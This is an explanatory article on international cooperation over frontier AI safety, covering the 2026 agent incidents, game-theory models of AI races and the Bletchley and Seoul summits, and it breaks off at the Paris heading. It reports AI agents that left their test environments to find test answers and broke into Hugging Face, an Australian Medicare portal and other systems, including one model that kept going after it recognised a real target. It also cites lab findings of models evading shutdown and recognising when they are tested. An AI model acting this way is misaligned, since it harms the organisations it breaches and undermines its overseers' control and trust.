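# International cooperation on frontier AI safety: summit diplomacy and great-power competition

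## What is frontier AI, and why do its risks cross borders?

International cooperation on frontier AI safety is the effort by governments to work together to manage the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence systems, while some of those governments compete to build them. It took its present form in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. It has since expanded to include further summits, United Nations bodies, coalitions of smaller states and direct talks between the United States and China.

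Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse data and help with research, unlike a program that only reads X-rays. The Australian government defines the term similarly in its Protective Security Policy Framework, the security rules for its own agencies. Because the definition is relative, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary now, and any rule that sets a fixed level of ability will soon be out of date.

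Many frontier systems now work as agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

### Who builds it

Very few organisations develop frontier AI. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, reported that American institutions had produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91 per cent of these models. "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier", and companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The American companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

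Computing power is even more concentrated. Developers train these models on large clusters of specialised chips, often called AI supercomputers. The panel estimated that in 2025 the United States hosted 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters, China 15 per cent and all other countries 10 per cent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which gives the same split between the two leaders, reports shares of its own dataset, so it leaves out any clusters its researchers could not find. The percentages are therefore a good guide to which country leads, but not to the world's total computing power.

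Both leaders also rely on suppliers elsewhere. ASML in Europe makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and TSMC in East Asia makes the most advanced chips. Each has at least 80 per cent of its world market, as does the American chip designer NVIDIA.

Because of this concentration, the US and Chinese governments have legal authority over nearly all the developers that matter, so a few decisions by them could in principle achieve a lot. Other governments face the risks without that authority. According to the Scientific Panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model and depend on systems they cannot build or inspect.

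### The agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several American companies disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into outsiders' computer systems.

In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had reduced some of their usual restraints. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) dates the break-in to 9 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. The public did not learn whose agents they were until 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) took responsibility. OpenAI said the agents had left their test environment and gone looking for the answers to the test.

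OpenAI could have acted sooner. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. The agents had also entered other companies' systems. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was still searching its records for more, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*.

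OpenAI's admission led Anthropic, its main rival, to review its own tests. Anthropic began on 23 July and by the next day had found three organisations that its Claude models had breached, the earliest in April. It notified them on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the breaches. Anthropic mostly blames a faulty set-up in which the testers told the models they had no internet access when they did, so the models mistook real targets for part of the exercise. This explains much of what happened, but not all of it, because one of the three models recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and carried on anyway.

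OpenAI and Hugging Face are both headquartered in the United States, and American authorities had some legal power to respond to what had happened between them. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. The breach that set off an international dispute had happened earlier, in June, without anyone outside the company knowing. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending had entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order the documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which show how the news spread.

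| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Who knew |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data. Nobody notices. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox. |
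| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness. It also tells Australia's signals intelligence agency. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI safety institute learn of it. |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York. |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the date of the call to the signals agency and the government's count of the delay, 84 days from breach to notice. The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June* describes the case as the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent.

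The direct damage was small, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patient records. The delays on both sides are more troubling. OpenAI held the information for about four weeks, and the news then took nine more days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but should have told those affected much sooner. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

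### Three dangers that one state can create for another

The UN Security Council discussed AI on the day of Albanese's announcement. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, told the Council's members that they faced a threat "that none can contain alone", The Indian Express reported. How far a country can contain the threat alone depends on the particular danger.

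**Misuse** is the deliberate use of a model to do harm, above all in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons. The worry is that a capable model gives a novice skills that used to take years of training. The evidence for this is already strong in hacking. Australia's signals intelligence agency warned that frontier AI is cutting the time it takes to exploit a software flaw from days to hours, according to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*. The summer's incidents add to that evidence, but they have no bearing on biology, where the fear is that a model could guide someone through producing a dangerous pathogen. An outbreak would spread from wherever it began, regardless of which country's model had helped cause it.

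A government can order developers on its own territory to build in safeguards, but it cannot stop an attacker from using a model from another country. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are even harder to control because users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither see what they do nor take the model back. Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue told the Security Council that the company had fought off OpenAI's agents with the help of a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Attackers can also choose less restricted models from abroad, and strict rules in one country may leave defenders there with weaker tools than their attackers have.

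**Loss of control** occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The Hugging Face breach fits the first part of this definition well but the second only partly. OpenAI did not know what the agents were doing at the time, but it easily shut down the research model once it understood what had happened. OpenAI describes the agents as fixated on a narrow test, with no larger aim. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is concerned about a harder version of the problem. It found that developers have no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, that some models in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that leading models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them.

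The gap in national rules here is geographic. Australia could repair its portal and threaten legal consequences afterwards, but it had no say in how an American company isolated or monitored its tests. Those were the only measures that would have kept the agent out of other people's systems.

National rules would not be enough to manage these risks, even if the United States wrote good ones. Every company that disclosed a breach that summer was American, so good American rules on testing and notification would have covered all of the cases. But those rules would not reach a Chinese developer, and every other country's safety would depend on what Washington chose to require. President Donald Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that international bodies should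 help countries build up their own capacity and leave aside any "global regulatory scheme".

**Military escalation by mistake** happens when a state takes an accident or a machine's error for a deliberate attack and answers with force. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. AI could create this kind of danger in two ways. Armed forces may rely on systems that misread a threat or act faster than an officer can check them, or a civilian AI agent may stray into a rival's military network, where it would look much like an enemy operation.

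Nothing that happened in 2026 came close to this, and the danger remains an inference. But the dates above make the second route easier to imagine. Five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's admission, even though the two companies were on good terms. A delay like that could be more dangerous if the same agent turned up in a missile-warning network during a crisis. A state can insist that its own officers make the final decision on the use of weapons, but it can't make a rival do the same or believe that an intrusion was an accident. Before a crisis starts, the two states need an incident channel, an agreed line through which governments warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks.

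### What governments can agree to

Diplomats use "agreement" for texts of very different weight. Suppose states want a company to promptly tell a foreign government when the company's AI agent has broken into that government's systems. They could pursue this modest aim in at least four ways.

On 21 September 2026, twenty states and the European Union issued a declaration on frontier AI, initiated by Norway and Finland. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists what they asked for, including mandatory testing before release, shared methods for reporting serious incidents, and consideration of whether to create an international institution. Neither the United States nor China signed. A declaration only states what its signatories believe or intend, so a government that signed and did nothing would break no law. Declarations are still useful because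 they record governments' positions and give officials a text to cite later, but this one alone would not have got the email to Canberra any sooner.

A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company or government to do a particular thing. It can be far more exact than a declaration ("we will notify victims within three days"), and a company can make one without waiting for any state. The company can also abandon it, though doing so damages its reputation. In some places, the notices sent in 2026 were not backed by even a voluntary commitment. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying was at their discretion and said they would welcome a legal duty to do it, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

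A technical standard is an agreed written method for doing or measuring something, such as how to isolate a test, what counts as a serious incident, or how many hours a company has to report one and to which office. International bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish thousands of them. Following a standard is usually optional until a law or a contract requires it. But without one, companies with a legal duty to "report serious incidents" each decide what is serious, and two companies that both say they have tested a model may have done quite different things. This is roughly the case now. The Scientific Panel found that developers set their own thresholds for when a model is too risky to deploy, with no standardised evaluation and no outside check.

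Only a treaty binds states under international law. It is a written agreement that takes effect for a state once that state consents, normally by ratifying it, and it does not bind states that stay out. Treaties reach companies indirectly, because each member has to pass or apply its own laws to make its companies comply. Some treaties provide for inspectors and penalties and others for neither, so the label "treaty" is a weak guide to how much effect an agreement will have.

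Australia has not waited for any of the four. On 10 November Albanese announced plans for mandatory reporting by AI companies and a regulator that can impose significant penalties, in legislation due to go before parliament in 2027. A national law like this is binding and far quicker to make than a treaty. It can require OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the next breach of an Australian website, but it doesn't give the same right to Kenya, which also signed the September declaration.

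## Why is it hard for rival states to cooperate on AI safety?

Only Washington and Beijing, not Australia's planned law, can make American and Chinese developers work more carefully. Both governments would suffer from an engineered epidemic or an AI system that nobody could stop, so they seem to have good reason to agree on precautions. But precautions take time, and each government worries that the other would use that time to get ahead.

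Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that worry should determine whether states cooperate.

### One choice, three games

In an invented example, two rival states are developing frontier AI, and each must choose to be careful or fast without knowing the other's choice. A careful state tests every model thoroughly and waits when the results are bad. A fast state skips most of that. If we leave disasters aside for now, each state gets a benefit of 3 when both are careful. When only one is fast, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 1. When both are fast, neither gains a lead and each gets 2.

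Each fast state also has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, independently of the other. If one or both cause a disaster, each state loses a total of L. The chance of that loss is therefore 50 per cent with one fast state and 75 per cent with two. The table gives the average result for one state at three values of L.

| L | Both careful | Fast, rival careful | Careful, rival fast | Both fast |
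|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.75 |

When L is 1, a state does better by going fast whatever its rival does. Both states therefore go fast and get 1.25 each, though they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a thought experiment that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Two arrested partners must each decide whether to betray the other, and each is tempted to, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. The example has this form whenever L is below 2, because a state that overtakes a careful rival gains 1 and loses only half of L.

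When L is between 2 and 4, the example becomes a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can bring down a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. With L at 3, each state does best by matching its rival. If the rival is careful, care yields 3 and speed 2.5; if the rival goes fast, care yields −0.5 and speed −0.25. Either outcome is stable once both states expect it, so each state's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be careful. If that probability is p, being careful yields 3p − 0.5(1 − p) on average and going fast yields 2.5p − 0.25(1 − p), so care is the better choice if p is above one third. The general threshold is 4/L − 1, so at an L of 2.5 a state would need to be more than 60 per cent sure that its rival would be careful.

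Above 4, a state does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. A reckless rival can still ruin a careful state, but that state gains nothing by being reckless too.

Suppose one government believes that L is 1 and the other believes that it is 3. The first thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and goes fast. The second would be careful if the first were too, but it knows what the first believes and expects it to go fast, so it does the same. When states disagree about the risk, they also disagree about which game they are in, and promises will not resolve that disagreement. This is one reason governments have put effort into shared risk assessments.

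Mistrust can also grow between two states that both want to be careful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, starts from the fact that states have no higher authority to protect them, so they build up their own strength even when they have no wish to dominate. Scholars of international relations call the result a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. In the example, suppose that L is 3 and a state stays careful because it puts the chance of a careful rival at 50 per cent. The rival then doubles its computing power, purely as insurance. The first state cannot see the motive, so it cuts its estimate to 30 per cent and goes fast, and the rival concludes that it was right to insure.

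### How much safety does a race leave?

Safety is usually a matter of degree, and *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models it that way. Most later work on AI races starts from this model, in which n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

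A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Enmity is measured relative to the fear of disaster, so a government that comes to fear disaster more will act as if it hated its rival less.

In a simple model of a race to build AI, where every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins in equilibrium, and reducing safety only makes its victory more dangerous. If the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety level, the probability of avoiding disaster, more than Δ below the leader's. This is worthwhile only if the gain from winning, which is the leader's safety level times the enmity between the teams (e), exceeds the extra risk, Δ. The leader therefore chooses a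 safety level of Δ/e, the highest that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity reduces it to 40 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know less. The next table applies them with µ at 2 and enmity at 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
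|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add danger because each team has a smaller chance of winning by skill alone, so it has less to lose by cutting precautions. Information also adds danger because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions, while a team that knows nothing cannot tell whether doing so would help. Both rules have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, only weak teams cut precautions, and a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win.

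*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model is static and assumes a disaster hits every competitor equally. Each team chooses only once, so no team can watch what a rival does next, punish it for breaking a promise or earn anything along the way. The finding about information depends heavily on the model being static.

### When rivals can watch and respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop technology at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. The firms care only about profit, which a disaster would end.

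Even these firms can hold back if racing is risky enough. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible development speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and r the risk from racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster. If r is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to the pace of safety research. If r is above (1 − g)α, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, but "pacing" is. In pacing, the leader waits for both safety research and its rival to catch up. Between the two cutoffs, either can happen. For example, if g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

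This is the same progression as in the invented example, from prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt to care, except that a leader that starts too far ahead of safety research keeps racing even at high risk, because it would lose too much by waiting. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain.

The two papers seem to disagree about information, but they consider different kinds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are before making a single choice, while in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms learn whether a rival has slowed down. One way for those firms to keep to a slower pace is for each to hold back as long as it sees the other doing so, and to race once it finds out otherwise. If a firm can hide new models for long enough, it builds a big lead before its rival reacts, and at middling levels of risk the arrangement breaks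 down. A state that wants restraint therefore has more reason to reveal whether it has slowed down than how strong it is.

Being able to see a rival stop may not be enough to secure cooperation either. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race in which stopping is permanent and each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can do harm because it gives each firm more reason to wait for the other to stop first. The paper opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These are the preferences of players in a stag hunt,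 but a chief executive risks little by stating them, and neither man speaks for a government.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states choosing between a moratorium and a race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If two states are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty about the technology, a mutual moratorium is stable in the model once each state counts a catastrophe as about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. A state pauses while its rival races only if that ratio reaches about 8.9. If the winner's advantage is 30 per cent smaller, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that cumulative risks such as misuse could create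 conditions for cooperation.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that fear of coming second can keep players racing however large the catastrophe. The invented example shows how this might happen if we change it so that a single fast state makes disaster certain. Against a fast rival, a careful state now gets 1 − L and a fast one gets 2 − L, so speed is better by 1 even if L is enormous. If both states were already careful, neither would have reason to switch, but neither would start being careful alone. The incentive to race therefore depends largely on whether one state's restraint lowers the risk when the other shows none.

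Governments can't use a model to find out how large L is. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. The evidence in their paper is mainly open letters, American polls and government steps such as the Bletchley summit. It shows growing concern but doesn't measure what the leaders in Washington and Beijing believe. Some American officials have said the reverse, including Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, whom Lawfare quotes as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

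### Agreement, a decisive lead or sabotage

In a stag hunt, an agreement only has to give each side reason to believe that the other will probably be careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise alone isn't enough, because when L is 1 a state still gets 3.5 by breaking it instead of 3. The agreement would need an expected penalty for cheating of more than 0.5, which means a penalty of more than 1 if cheats are caught half the time.

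Hendrycks and colleagues think a moratorium would fail this test. Armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger the halt, and both sides would continue in secret without verification (a means for each party to check that the others are complying). *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calling hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". The objection is serious for any broad halt that nobody can check. It is weaker against a duty to report accidents, which is easy to honour and which states would gain little by breaking.

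Others want to secure a lead before they prioritise safety. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarises two influential versions of this view from 2024. Amodei proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would build AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips and then bargain from strength. Aschenbrenner wrote that the free world's survival was at stake. The strategy has a safety argument as well as a political one, because a state that is far ahead can slow down when development becomes dangerous without being overtaken. Under the Δ/e formula, a leader with four times the gap can maintain four times the safety.

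A rival can also respond to a state's lead. Roussel and colleagues find a range of cases, which they call "subversion", in which a leader with a comfortable gap pauses for safety and the laggard uses the pause to try to catch up, so the danger now comes from the laggard. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, makes an opponent more likely to race too. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to attack or otherwise obstruct an American project to gain a monopoly rather than wait for it to succeed. A state also has to move fast to gain a lead, so it takes on risk immediately in return for caution later.

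In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. That depends largely on whether the greatest danger lies in the race or in the ambiguous period before anyone has AGI, which the collection's contributors debate.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by analogy with the nuclear stand-off. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance would first spy on the project, then secretly spoil its training runs, then attack its data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons, and as a last resort bomb them. Large data centres are easy to see from space, and burying them would add years and enormous cost. States should therefore expect any bid for a monopoly to fail, which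 ought to discourage them from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make their escalation steps clear, build data centres away from cities and accept inspections to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary AI services.

The main danger of deterring rivals through sabotage is misjudgement. Hendrycks and colleagues favour covert sabotage partly because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage hard to detect. But deterrence works only if the target knows that someone has punished it, and why. A government whose most important training run has failed by accident may suspect sabotage and retaliate against a rival that did nothing. The two sides would also have to agree on which projects count as a bid for dominance, which is difficult when the same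 chips can serve customers one month and train a new model the next. At best the threat of sabotage gives governments more time, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the stand-off to last for decades.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prioritize resilience, so that it can avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or restrict it. This strategy is easier to begin than a treaty because it does not require a rival's cooperation, but preparing at home does not make a rival's developers more careful.

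### Does talk of a race create one?

These arguments all assume that two states are racing, but in The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. They saw no sign of a state crash programme and said the Chinese government was mainly trying to spread AI through the economy. They also said that American companies were using the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. Transformer reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because it could bring about the race it describes.

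In the invented example, talk of a race can be self-fulfilling if L is 3. A government that hears every day that its rival is sprinting will lower its estimate of p, and once that estimate falls below one third, it will sprint too. Its rival then has real evidence of a race. If L is 1, such talk makes no difference, because both states would sprint anyway. Talk of a race can therefore cause one only if the underlying game is something like a stag hunt.

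There is little direct evidence that one state's talk of an AI race weakens safety advocates in a rival state, but the publication Transformer reported one case from a 2025 conference in Shanghai. The conference took place just as the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

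Others reply that the competition is real, whatever anyone calls it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees "two barely controlled AI races", one among companies and one between the superpowers. Critics of a moratorium point to the head of China's Alibaba, who in 2025 announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Beijing's plans can also change faster than outsiders can detect. This reply is convincing about commercial and military rivalry, which can put pressure on safety even if the rivals don't share a goal. It is less convincing about a race to a single decisive prize, since one company's ambition doesn't establish that there is a national programme. The distinction matters because, in both Armstrong and colleagues' model and Roussel and colleagues', states take more risks when they believe that the winner takes everything.

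### Safety work that rivals can share

Rival states have sometimes helped each other with safety. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

AI safety research is harder to separate from the thing it protects. Training a model on human feedback, for instance, makes it both safer and more useful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, propose four tests for any joint project:

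- whether it would advance dangerous capabilities worldwide
- whether it would help the rival more than oneself
- whether it would expose other national secrets
- whether it would give a hostile partner an opening to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

They apply the tests to four kinds of work and judge verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations.

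| Kind of work | What makes sharing safer | What makes it risky |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | They mostly confirm claims that a developer has already made | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security; a partner may plant a flaw that lets it cheat |
| Protocols and best practices | They write down what both sides already know | States may bend standards to suit their own companies |
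| Shared infrastructure | Some testing software reveals little | Computing power and general tools can also serve capability research |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased output need no secrets | Methods that draw out a model's full abilities can improve it; tests of hacking skill may reveal secrets |

The risks of verification depend a good deal on how it is designed. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the host could inspect the aircraft first. A check on AI chips could similarly confirm only how much computing a developer had used. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find weaknesses, to guard against planted flaws.

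These are expert judgements about risk, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure how much each kind of work would improve safety. A project may be easy to share because it involves nothing either side cares about. Verification research passes most of the tests and also deals directly with the fear of secret cheating that makes it so hard to agree on a halt. A common definition of an AI incident, with rules on whom to notify, would be a more modest step, but two rivals could write one without showing each other their models.

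## What did the AI summits agree, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi?

Governments have held four AI summits, at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. Each produced at least one joint text, all of them voluntary. None of the texts contains a promise to warn another country that an AI agent has broken into its computers, though the summits were an obvious place for rival states to agree on a shared rule for reporting AI accidents. The wording on dangerous AI became more precise between Bletchley and Seoul, then much shorter as the number of signatories rose.

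### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain called the AI Safety Summit to identify the next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It kept the meeting to about 100 people from some 30 countries with relatively advanced AI, as the Washington think tank CSIS reports in *France's AI Action Summit*.

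China was the most disputed guest. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, invited it despite objections from his own party, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. That argument is strong when governments want to agree on what developers may do, because Beijing has authority over most frontier developers outside the United States. It is weaker when they want to compare methods of testing models, because some tests can reveal secrets. Britain's timetable allowed for both points. China joined the first day's talks and signed the declaration. On the second day, ten governments, the EU and ten AI companies and laboratories backed a separate statement on testing, and *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) does not list China among them.

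In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named two sources of danger, intentional misuse and problems in keeping AI under human control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, which gave the two rivals at least a shared description of the risk.

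The signatories promised much less about what they would do. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and for each to write its own risk-based policies, "recognising our approaches may differ". They asked developers to be as open as the context warranted about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities. They also resolved to support a research network and to meet again in 2024. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

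Britain used the Bletchley summit to start work that did not need every participant's agreement. The government told Parliament that it had launched an AI safety institute, commissioned a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio and encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies. The Bletchley Declaration did not specify what level of risk would be unacceptable or who would decide.

### Seoul, May 2024

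South Korea and Britain co-chaired the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. They set safety, innovation and inclusivity as equal goals. Inclusivity meant that poorer countries and groups should share in the benefits of AI. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the texts that governments agreed.

The leaders' declaration has only eleven signatories, the same ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. They supported the creation of AI safety institutes, and an annex sets out their ambition to link these institutes in an international network. The annex also lists steps that "may" follow, including monitoring AI harms and safety incidents. None of the four summits came closer than this to a common system for reporting accidents.

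A larger group of ministers, from 27 countries and the EU, went further on risk by describing two abilities that could make a model severely dangerous. One is giving real help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe unless reduced. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

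China attended the ministers' session but did not join the agreement, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported, so the first summit text to describe the danger precisely lacked one of the two governments that mattered most. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand were added.

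Companies made the most detailed promises in Seoul. Sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. Alibaba did not sign. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the update notice on *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024).

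Each signatory agreed to publish, before the Paris summit, a safety framework explaining how it would manage severe risks. The table summarises the main terms from the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents.

| What each company promised | What it left to the company |
|---|---|
| To assess a frontier model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Whether to use outside evaluators |
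| To set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to monitor how close its models come | Where to set them, with input from trusted outsiders |
| To explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, including how it will protect unreleased models from theft | Which safeguards to use |
| Not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold | The judgement that this point has come |
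| To assign staff and resources to all this, and keep improving its methods | How many |
| To report publicly on how it is keeping the commitments | What to withhold as dangerous or commercially sensitive |

The promise not to develop or deploy was stronger than anything the governments had offered, and it contained no exception for a company whose competitors carried on. If only one company kept the promise, it would be in the position of the careful state in the prisoner's dilemma. But the signatories also said their approaches "may evolve" with the science, and that they would publish any changes and the reasons for them. A company could therefore relax a threshold openly and still comply.

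The commitments would also have done little to help Australia in the case of the Medicare portal. Signatories agreed to share details they could not publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, and defined a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for OpenAI is the United States. The terms include no duty towards the government of a country where a model does damage.

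### Paris, February 2025

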